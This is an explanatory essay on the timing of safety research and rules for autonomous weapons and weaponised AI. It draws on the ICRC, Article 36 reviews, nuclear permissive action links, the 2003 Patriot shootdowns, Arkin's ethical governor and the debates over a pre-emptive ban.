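# When to start safety research and set rules for autonomous weapons and weaponised AI

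## What the dispute about timing is about

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Governments, armed forces, campaigners and researchers have argued for more than a decade about when to deal with the dangers of such weapons. They disagree about whether the dangers are already here, how long rules can wait, and whether safety research should begin before or during the weapons' development. The same disagreements now extend to general-purpose AI models, which people can use for cyber attacks and other harm.

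### Where the line falls

The definition is based on what a weapon does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the organisation that promotes the laws of war, also uses it, and the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes how these weapons work. Once a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement, weight or a radar signal, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. The person who switched it on therefore cannot know exactly what, when or where it will strike.

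An autonomous weapon attacks a particular target that no person chose. A munition that circles over a district and dives on any radar that starts transmitting is an autonomous weapon, because nobody chose that particular radar. A remotely piloted drone is not, because its operator watches the video feed, picks out a truck and fires. A drone that steers itself onto a truck its operator has marked is not an autonomous weapon either, even if the radio link drops on the way and the drone finishes the flight alone, because a person chose the truck.

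An autonomous weapon doesn't need AI. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and it also includes warship guns that shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. States have proposed rival definitions, so two governments may mean different machines by "autonomous weapon".

Weaponised AI overlaps with autonomous weapons and includes any AI system that people build or use to cause harm in conflict or crime. A munition that recognises tanks with a neural network belongs to both categories. A simple landmine is not weaponised AI because it contains no AI. A language model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network is weaponised AI, although nobody designed it as a weapon.

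Safety research means work to find out how a system can fail or how people can misuse it, and to prevent both. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the example of an enemy who alters the look of a school bus so that a targeting system mistakes it for a military transport. Safety research includes finding that weakness before an enemy does, and inventing a way for inspectors to check that a state has kept an agreement. "Rules" here means treaties, national laws, military directives and company policies that limit what people build or use.

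### The law that already applies

The laws of war (international humanitarian law) bind whoever uses a weapon, autonomous or not. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They may not launch an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage. With most weapons, a commander makes these judgements about a particular target at a particular moment. The ICRC argues that with an autonomous weapon, the commander has to make them in advance, for every strike the weapon might carry out across its whole area of operation while it is active. For example, a civilian truck that an army borrows to carry soldiers is a lawful target only while it is used that way, but a target profile for "truck" would match it at any time. The ICRC concludes that commanders can make these judgements in advance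 only under tight limits on targets, area and duration.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires each member state to review a new weapon before using it, to determine whether international law would forbid it "in some or all circumstances". More than 170 states belong to the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. The true number may be higher, because the count is old and states tend to keep their reviews secret. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol but review their weapons anyway, the United States as a matter of policy rather than legal duty. Reviews can also cover software. France, Germany and Japan are among the states that count some cyber operations as attacks even when they cause no physical damage, and on that view the software behind them is a weapon.

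Governments have often turned to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for new rules on a particular kind of weapon. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons, and its members decide by consensus. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, explain that consensus means that no state formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, since a government can dislike much of a text and still let it pass, but it still allows one government to block a decision that all the others support.

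Elvira Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, traces the consensus rule to 1980, when delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Later meetings treated this as a precedent. By Rosert's count, the members have since banned only one more category of weapon, blinding lasers, in a 1995 protocol. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions had to negotiate them elsewhere. Disputes over procedure can also hold up a meeting. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), a campaigner's account, describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, so the states met only informally. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the consensus rule, and in November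 2026 the members extended them by two years.

### The stages of a weapon's life

Article 36 requires a state to review a weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption", all of which come before anyone fires it. The dispute about timing covers more stages, from concept through development, testing, fielding (putting the weapon into the hands of forces) and use to the weapon's spread to others.

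While a weapon is only a concept, researchers have no system to examine, but they can study the general class, work out what sort of failure to expect, and design verification methods. States lose little by banning the weapon at this point, because no army has to give anything up. The ICRC ranks two early bans among the most successful in history, the 1868 St Petersburg Declaration on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, and attributes their success partly to the fact that nobody had yet fielded those weapons. Two cases are weak evidence, though, and states may have agreed so readily because they did not much want the weapons.

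During development, engineers can still change the design. At this stage it is easy to specify a link that lets the user call off an attack, or a mechanism that disables the weapon after an hour, but either is hard to add to ten thousand finished munitions. Rules can require such features, and the ICRC wants a treaty that does. Lawyers who review a design at this stage can also send it back for changes before a state has paid for a production line.

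Testing turns general worries into measurements. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. A reviewer needs those separate results, not just an average score, to approve the vehicle with conditions attached. Even a good score may mislead, because if the engineers cannot explain why a neural network makes the right choices, its record may owe more to luck than the tests reveal.

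When forces field a weapon, rules can still limit where they use it, for how long and against what targets. A state that buys the weapon must carry out its own review, and may not rely on the maker's assurances or another state's conclusions.

Some failures show up only in use. Enemies jam, spoof and hack, and their own automated systems may interact with the weapon in ways that testing did not reproduce. Research that ends at fielding will miss these problems. A software update can also return a fielded weapon to the development stage. Buchan holds that a material change makes a weapon "new" again, so it should be reviewed again. His example is a program that defends a state's own networks, which programmers then modify to pursue attackers into the attackers' networks.

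In the last stage, the weapons spread to other states, armed groups and criminals. Before the November 2026 meeting, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to such groups unless states prohibit them, according to the Turkish outlet Anews. At that stage, rules have to work through export controls and policing, because criminal gangs don't sign treaties. Researchers can still help by building defences.

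General-purpose AI models fit this sequence badly. A company develops a model to write code or answer questions, and it becomes a weapon only when somebody uses it as one, which could happen on the day of release or years later. No weapons review takes place when development begins. The closest case in Buchan is surveillance software that a state develops for its police, which the state must review once it decides that the software has a military use.

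### Three questions that people run together

"When should we act?" can mean at least three things. The first is whether the danger is present, which is a question of fact about weapons and their use. The second is whether rules can wait, which depends on how much harm delay would do and on whether a rule written today would fit the weapons of ten years from now. The third is when safety research should start, which depends on how much researchers can learn without a finished system and how long the work takes.

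Whether the danger is already present depends heavily on the definition. If the category includes mines, autonomous weapons have been maiming civilians for generations, and the danger is clearly present. The dispute is about newer kinds, above all mobile weapons with AI that attack people or operate where civilians live. The ICRC describes current practice as fairly restrained. Armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a human supervisor who can intervene. Yet the ICRC also calls autonomous weapons "an immediate cause of humanitarian concern", largely because the trend is towards more kinds of target and setting, swarms, and AI in the targeting process.

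Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A defence official could accept that autonomous drones are killing people now and still think a treaty premature, because she believes that existing law already forbids the worst uses, or that negotiators would adopt a definition that the technology will soon make outdated. Anews reports that governments disagree about whether existing law is enough.

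States set a precedent for making rules before harm occurs when they banned blinding lasers. The ICRC argues in the same way about autonomous weapons that attack people. It says that autonomous weapons are currently used against objects, and that a ban on anti-personnel ones would work best if states agreed to it before anyone develops them.

A person's view on research does not follow from their position on either of these. A general who opposes any treaty may want a lot of safety research early, because his own troops will be near the weapon. A campaigner who wants a treaty immediately may think the same research would make an unacceptable weapon respectable. Someone who thinks the danger is close may still prefer to hold most of the research money until there is a real system to test.

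Evidence of a present danger is not enough to show that earlier action would have reduced it. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians last year, for example, a treaty might still have failed to prevent those deaths, and research five years earlier might still have missed the fault.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Much of the disagreement about when to set rules and start research comes from a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes him on this stage: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the harms are clear, changing course is slow and expensive.

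Control gets harder as people and institutions arrange their affairs around a technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points to the groups that then have an interest in keeping it. For a weapon, these would be its manufacturers, the units trained to use it and the planners who have written it into their doctrine. Weapons are also hard to give up because an adversary has them too, which is not true of most civilian technologies. The ICRC observes that military powers have been reluctant to renounce anti-personnel mines before their potential adversaries do, and it sees the same reluctance behind the lack of progress on nuclear disarmament.

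Both sides can cite the dilemma. Those who want a ban now can point to the difficulty of controlling a technology once it is established, and those who want to wait can point to the difficulty of predicting its effects early on. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on technology cite the dilemma constantly but engage much less with Collingridge's advice on what to do. He advised decision-makers to keep several options open, to prefer technologies that tolerate error, and to choose paths they can correct later at a bearable cost. For a weapon, this might mean buying small numbers first, limiting how long each one stays active, and keeping the crewed alternative in service.

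Genus and Stirling argue that the knowledge people need to avoid big mistakes may come from similar decisions, even when they know little about how the new technology will operate. If so, people are less ignorant at the start than the dilemma implies. This matters a good deal for autonomous weapons, because a weapon that goes off when anything triggers its sensor is an old problem. States agreed limits on automatic submarine mines in 1907, including a requirement that certain mines become harmless once their users lose control of them.

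## Before 2012: safety work done before, during and after earlier weapons were built

The 1907 limits on submarine mines were rules, not safety research. The American nuclear programme did some of its safety research before the first bomb existed and some only after the United States had sent bombs abroad.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might be hot enough to make hydrogen nuclei in air and water fuse into helium. Each fusion would release more energy and heat more air. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023), people feared that this runaway reaction would quickly consume the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the heads of the bomb project, said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance,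 according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

Teller gave the problem to a colleague, Emil Konopinski. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, recalled in a 1991 interview that Konopinski had shown ignition to be "incredibly impossible". Physics Forums user undefined314 has quoted the passage.

A nuclear fire can spread through air only if each newly heated layer gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses it. The layer gains energy mainly from collisions between nitrogen nuclei, which the physicists judged to be the most dangerous reaction in air. It loses energy when its hot electrons swerve past nuclei and give off radiation, which escapes because air is so transparent to it.

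Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so the physicists chose the more dangerous value wherever they were unsure and assumed that any two nuclei that met with enough energy would react. Even so, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, but reaching the most dangerous temperatures would have required a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In a fireball that large, a further effect would have drained energy from the electrons and stopped the reaction.

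Sources disagree on the dates. The Institute of Physics of the Polish Academy of Sciences dates the surviving report, LA-602 by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, to April 1946, nine months after the first test. Hackaday says the findings were published about six months before the test, which cannot be true of LA-602. The physicists probably did the calculation during the war and wrote it up fully afterwards. If so, LA-602 is good evidence of how the argument worked but weaker evidence of how thoroughly anyone had checked it by July 1945. Even in 1946, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted more work done, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments.

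### Locks for weapons already in Europe

A permissive action link is a coded lock in a nuclear weapon's control or firing system that prevents anyone without the code from detonating it. The United States began fitting these locks only after it had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe. At a *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962), a defence official told members of Congress that three classes of delivery system were already in Europe, for air strikes, for the battlefield and for air defence. Allied forces operated some of these systems. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, but the committee had long complained that this custody was a fiction.

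The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, records that officials worried about "an Ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (June 1962), Kennedy committed the government to buy locks for all weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed" to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. This required extra money from Congress. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (March 1963) then gave the programme top priority.

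Physicists could work out early whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere because the answer depended on nature and would be the same whoever held the bomb. A rough calculation was enough, since they could use pessimistic assumptions where measurements were missing. Nobody on the project had a reason to avoid the question either, because ignition would have killed them too.

The need for a lock depended on who would hold the weapons, where, and under whose orders. In 1945 there was no NATO and the United States had no nuclear weapons in Europe, so physics research at Los Alamos could not have revealed the problem. This explains the delay only up to the 1950s, when the weapons went to Europe and the risk of theft or unauthorised use became obvious. After that, the main obstacle was military priorities. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could improve both safety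 and readiness, they ranked readiness higher, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough. After Kennedy intervened, engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that did much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons, developed the locks in a crash programme. Their speed suggests that technical difficulty had little to do with the delay. They also changed the name from "prescribed" to "permissive" action links, hoping it would sound less restrictive to the military.

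The locks also show that late safety work can succeed. A lock protects as soon as its owner installs it, unlike an arms-control limit, which other states have to verify. But Kennedy's order had to cover weapons that had already spent years spread across a continent without locks.

### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

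John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist, worked on the Patriot from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that one of the contractor's engineers told him they had adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything on Safeguard's radar would be an enemy warhead, but the Patriot had to work in lower, crowded skies, among friendly aircraft. Before the Patriot entered service in 1984, Hawley and his colleagues found that its automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning that it coped badly with ambiguous situations. The Army told its units not to use that mode.

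In the 1991 Gulf War, units switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage every step of an interception. Hawley says the Army came home overconfident, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the automatic mode, but he could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

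The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into an accident on the night of 22 March 2003, when an RAF Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the aircraft began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than those Iraq was known to have.

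The battery then sent the Tornado an electronic query. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers such queries automatically, in a system called Identification Friend or Foe (IFF). The Tornado's transponder did not answer the encrypted query, most likely because its power supply had failed, which the cockpit might not have shown. The battery could not use the simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft were using, because it had not loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached headquarters only through a radio relay and had poor information about the airspace.

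The crew saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had included little about false alarms. They fired. According to the inquiry, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

A person therefore decided to launch, based on a label that the machine supplied. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found that the crew had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, and traced the misidentification to the transponder. The British inquiry named the transponder as one of eight contributory factors. Another was the rules of engagement, so a crew could obey the rules and still shoot down an ally.

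**The F/A-18.** After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but told units to keep their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, this was in effect an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The missile killed the F/A-18's pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White.

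Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. Hawley writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, then searched for a target and found the jet. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, Central Command said that a battery mistook the jet itself for a missile and the coordination centre repeated the mistake. False tracks were a known problem by then. Another report in the database describes a journalist with a Patriot unit who learned that its screens sometimes showed incoming missiles that did not exist.

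An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both incidents had followed their training. He believed the Army had drilled them in set procedures, although their real job was to judge whether the machine was right. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within a minute, and Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

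### Which Patriot faults could testing have found?

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's performance against missiles a substantial success. All nine missiles that threatened defended areas met an interceptor, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the same period, which the board put at more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If Patriot units mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, they would see about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of the "missiles" on their screens would be friendly aircraft. A test that fires target drones at a battery with no friendly aircraft around cannot reveal this problem.

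Tests and training exercises had already revealed some of the faults. The board says the poor performance of the encrypted IFF mode was "not exactly a surprise", because it had shown up in many training exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Hawley had reported the brittleness of the automatic mode twenty years earlier, and he says operational tests between the two wars had produced some of the same kinds of incident. *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, includes his recollection of an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that "an insect could land on it" and change the settings. He found the problem in tests with users, but the Army fielded the panel because it had already spent the money.

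More realistic tests would probably have exposed other faults. A trial with many friendly aircraft, some with dead transponders, should have shown that the criteria for identifying missiles were too broad. An engineer could have tested for the Tornado's own fault by cutting power to the transponder on the ground and checking whether a warning appeared in the cockpit. The ground crew checked the transponder before the flight and found it working, but that check could not show how it would behave when it failed. The call for research into its failure modes came only afterwards, from the inquiry.

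No peacetime test could have covered the standby procedure, because commanders improvised it between the two shootdowns. But they could have rehearsed it once before relying on it, which would have shown them what "ready" did in automatic mode. The missing communications equipment is harder to blame on inadequate testing, although testers could have tested a battery that had lost contact with its headquarters.

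Hawley's 1992 paper is the best evidence that somebody could have foreseen the general pattern. After the war, a member of the Army's investigating team read it and told him that it had "predicted everything that happened". This deserves some caution because Hawley is reporting praise for his own work. But the Defense Science Board made much the same diagnosis, writing that the operating method was largely automatic, that operators had learned to trust the software, and that neither suited the conditions in Iraq. The Army had known about the danger for years and did not act on it. The same research done earlier would have changed little unless somebody had the authority to stop or alter the system.

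Some research also required a working system. Hawley says that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur, but poor at predicting when or how often. He says they are also better at telling designers how to avoid errors once a prototype exists than while the design is still on paper. But *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to 90 percent of decisions relevant to safety are made at the concept stage. If Hawley and the study are both right, specialists can give their most useful advice only after most of the important decisions have been made.

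*Machine Failing* and Hawley both blame the way the Pentagon buys systems. It fixes the requirements first, then designs, builds, tests and deploys in sequence, so soldiers try the system only when changing it has become very expensive. Both want the Pentagon to give users prototypes early and revise the requirements as it learns. Without this, designers can misjudge how soldiers will use a system, as an earlier Patriot failure shows. In 1991 a Patriot failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because a timing error in its software grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction but did not hurry to install it, because they doubted that soldiers would run the computer for so long without restarting it.

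Better development would not have removed all the danger. Hawley calls the 2003 shootdowns "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when small faults in a complicated system can combine in unexpected ways. After the war, the Army changed its training to teach crews to question the machine. Yet in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still happened in tests of Patriot software, especially when events did not go as planned.

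### Arkin's ethical governor

The nuclear locks and most of the Patriot research dealt with weapons that existed or were in development. From 2007 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked on a safety device for weapons that nobody had yet built. The US Army Research Office funded him and his colleagues. In a chapter for the UN disarmament office, Arkin defines lethal autonomy much as the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon, although in his scheme people still give the robot its mission.

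The "ethical governor" takes its name from the device that kept steam engines within a safe speed. It is software that sits between the part of the robot that proposes actions and the part that carries them out. When the robot proposes to fire, the governor turns what the sensors and maps report into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". It then runs three checks:

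1. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement for the mission. If the attack would break even one, the governor blocks it.
2. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. At least one must apply, because the robot may not fire just because nothing forbids it.
3. It estimates collateral damage. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries different release points, throws out any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one that would do the least harm. If even that would do too much harm for the military importance of the target, it tries a weaker weapon. If no weapon will do, the robot holds its fire.

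When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible to the robot's planning software, so that the robot or its commander can make another plan. The rules drawn from the laws of war are stored in long-term memory, and two people must approve any change to them.

Arkin's team demonstrated this with a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy inside a zone where it may attack. A hospital is to the west, an apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. Attacking the convoy itself breaks no prohibition, and the drone has orders to engage convoys, so the attack passes the first two checks.

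The governor then tests a 500-pound guided bomb. The team had given the bomb a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy, against 20 percent for a Hellfire missile. The governor rejects one release point because structural damage would reach the hospital, and others because the bomb would damage the apartment building and the target does not justify so many deaths. It then finds a point that spares both buildings, and it allows the attack, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. In another scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocks the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property.

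These runs show that the logic works as its designers intended, but they provide little evidence of how well it would protect anyone in a real war. The simulation used invented weapon effects and an invented table of how much collateral damage each level of military importance would justify. Most importantly, it had already identified the targets as enemy soldiers and vehicles. A real robot would have to identify them using its sensors and estimate how certain it was, and the governor would block the attack if that certainty fell below a threshold. The team called it a major assumption that machines could identify targets accurately in the confusion of battle, and left the methods for weighing uncertain evidence to later work.

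### The objections to the governor, and Arkin's reply

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, became the best-known critic of this work. Lucas (2021) cites opposing papers that Sharkey and Arkin published in the same volume of the *Journal of Military Ethics* in 2010. Arkin's paper argued for ethical autonomy, and Sharkey's was entitled "Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting". Sharkey objects that the governor depends entirely on a perception system that does not exist. The laws of war require an attacker to recognise civilians, wounded soldiers and people who are surrendering, and recognising them depends on behaviour and context as much as appearance. Doing this reliably is harder for a machine than checking the result against a list of rules.

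The Patriot shootdowns support this objection. A governor on the battery that destroyed the Tornado would have let the crew fire, because the computer would have reported an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, the rules of engagement allowed self-defence against such missiles, and nothing suggested that civilians were nearby. The governor's certainty threshold would have helped only if the computer had rated its identification as uncertain.

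Sharkey also doubts that software can weigh civilian harm against military advantage, as the law requires. Arkin's prototype does this with a table that sets five levels of military necessity against four levels of damage. Someone has to decide beforehand what goes in each cell, and in the simulation someone had in effect decided that attacking the convoy justified the harm to the taxi.

Arkin responds to doubts about perception by arguing that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also misidentify people and sometimes kill them out of fear or anger. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure. Arkin concedes that the technology of the time was not good enough, but expects that robots may eventually tell combatants from civilians better than people can. He points out that they are already faster and stronger than humans and better at chess. These are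 weak grounds, because none of these abilities involves recognising a surrender. But he is right to compare robots with real soldiers rather than perfect ones, because a robot that made half as many mistakes as a soldier would save lives.

Critics also object to the research itself, arguing that it makes the weapons more acceptable. A government could tell its opponents that its robots have an ethical governor, and the word "ethical" would reassure people who never learned how many assumptions the governor depends on. The nuclear locks are a precedent. Kennedy withheld further weapons from the NATO allies until plans for the locks were in place, then resumed deliveries. The locks reduced the risk from each weapon that had one, but they also removed a reason not to send more.

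There is less evidence that the governor had any such effect. Paul Hyman, a science writer, asked Arkin whether the Pentagon meant to use his design. Arkin did not know, and said that after handing in a project "you get little or no feedback". Armed forces will also field a highly automated weapon without an ethical governor to make it respectable, as they did with the Patriot. Refusing to do safety research would not have kept the Patriot out of Iraq, and without that research Hawley might have had no warning to give.

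Arkin replied that military robots already carried weapons and were taking on more of the targeting, so researchers should address the problem before autonomous weapons arrived. He supported a moratorium on deploying lethal autonomous robots until they could meet the standards of the laws of war. He opposed the outright ban that Sharkey wanted, because it would give up the chance to reduce civilian deaths. Both men thought that nobody should field such robots yet, but they disagreed about whether anyone should try to make them good enough to field. A moratorium like Arkin's could end only when somebody had shown that a robot could tell soldiers from civilians in a real war, which Arkin had not tried to show in his simulations.

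## From 2012: whether to prohibit the weapons before they exist

Arkin wanted armed forces to hold off deploying autonomous weapons while researchers kept improving them. In their November 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch and the human rights clinic at Harvard Law School called instead for a treaty banning the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons before any country had them. They argued that governments would be harder to persuade after investing in the technology. In 2013 Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to press for such a treaty.

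### The case for an early ban

That summer, *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) had made a theoretical case for the ban. It argued that the right to life requires a person to judge, in each case, whether a killing is legitimate, and that nobody may hand this duty to a machine. Peter Asaro, a philosopher, had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 with Sharkey and two others.

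He wanted states to put the duty into a treaty before many such weapons appeared. An early ban would stop armies from gradually reaching autonomy by automating one function after another. It would also direct research money towards machines that help people make better decisions. A ban adopted after armies had spent the money would be less effective at both.

Asaro's principle suits early lawmaking because it doesn't depend on how good the machines become. His forecasts have dated. He expected AI systems to have "highly limited capabilities for learning" at best, just as neural networks trained on examples were starting to beat hand-written programs at recognising images. A treaty based on that forecast would soon have looked obsolete, but his principle would still forbid a machine that recognised civilians perfectly. The drawback is that it would forbid such a machine even if the machine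 killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do.

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked each state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on an international framework. He thought that serious reflection on earlier revolutions in warfare had mostly begun after the new weapons appeared, and that this time states had a chance to think first.

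A single government can start a moratorium without a treaty and lift it if its fears prove groundless, but it has no assurance that its rivals will pause too. Heyns's moratorium would have lasted until diplomats reached agreement, while the end of Arkin's depended on what robots could do. Heyns also wanted to halt testing, which would have made Arkin's condition very hard to meet.

All these proposals assume that states are more willing to give up a weapon before they own it. That is plausible, but states may also be slow to ban a weapon they can't yet picture.

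### Autonomy in small steps

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, thought the campaigners had misjudged how the weapons would arrive. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they expected armies to reach autonomy "one small automated step at a time". They described a small armed robot that scouts for infantry in a town. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a person, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the person can only veto it. A later version fires without asking unless it expects the harm to civilians to exceed a set level. If enemies jam the radio link, engineers may remove it and let the robot run on its own program.

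Aircraft could change in a similar way. A jet that turns faster than a person can follow needs weapons that react just as quickly. Fighters also attack targets on the ground, so automation built for air combat could spread to those attacks.

Asaro also feared a gradual slide towards autonomous weapons. He concluded that states should fix a limit in advance, presumably because no single step will look bad enough to refuse. Anderson and Waxman concluded that gradual change makes a ban hard to design and enforce. A fixed limit is therefore both more useful and harder to define when change is gradual, and neither side has a full answer to the other.

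Their second objection was humanitarian. Like Arkin, they thought machines might in some settings aim more precisely and fire with more restraint than human soldiers. In a shorter article, The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*, Anderson and Waxman called it "especially pernicious" to ban research before anybody knew what benefits it might bring. They admitted that nobody could say how large those benefits would be. In 2013 the benefits were as hypothetical as the harms campaigners predicted, so the Collingridge dilemma applied to both.

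Anderson and Waxman also doubted that a treaty would restrain the worst offenders. They predicted that somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, would build and sell an urban combat weapon that attacked anyone who was shooting but could not take account of nearby civilians. Such a weapon is much easier to build than a lawful one. States that obeyed a ban would then face it without autonomous defences of their own.

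Like the campaigners, Anderson and Waxman wanted to begin early. They said that the United States must act before international expectations hardened around either a ban or almost no limits. They wanted it to apply special scrutiny to weapons that choose their own targets, explain publicly how it reviews them, and develop common standards with its allies. The New Republic article ends by recommending this course "provided we start now". They disagreed with campaigners about the form the rules should take, preferring standards that grew out of decisions about particular weapons to a rule for the whole class.

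The Pentagon had made a start in November 2012 by publishing a directive on autonomy in weapons. But standards can grow out of weapons reviews only if states carry out reviews and tell each other about them, and Buchan's count suggests that few states carry them out. Anderson and Waxman recognised that secrecy was an obstacle and urged the United States to resist its own tendency towards it. Their plan still depended on armed forces volunteering information that they usually hide, and it set no date for judging whether it had failed.

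### Why not cyber weapons?

Anderson (2016) challenged the campaigners on timing in *Why the Hurry to Regulate Autonomous Weapon Systems–But Not Cyber-Weapons?* He pointed out that states already had cyber weapons and had used them, while he regarded weapons that were autonomous in the important sense as still hypothetical. He excluded landmines because they merely react, and he thought existing missile defences raised no serious legal doubt.

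Anderson also thought cyber weapons were far more dangerous than autonomous weapons. They can copy themselves and spread beyond anyone's control, while a robot can do harm only where it physically is. A small team can write a cyber weapon, and an attack on a military network may also reach the power grids and banks that share its connections. Yet nobody was campaigning to "Ban Killer Apps". A group of experts had written the *Tallinn Manual* on how existing law applies to cyber warfare, and governments were cautiously working out common practices. Anderson wanted the same patience for autonomous weapons and thought treaty talks were many years premature.

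He offered three explanations for the difference, which he called hypotheses:

- Many states can build cyber weapons and want to keep them. Only a few could build advanced autonomous weapons, so the others had an interest in holding those few back.
- Some Western European governments felt safe under American protection and adopted whatever cause their activists favoured. The activists had followed Human Rights Watch, which had chosen robots.
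- States that own cyber weapons have to think about what a treaty would cost them and whether anyone could enforce it. With weapons that didn't exist yet, diplomats could stay with sweeping principles, which favoured a ban.

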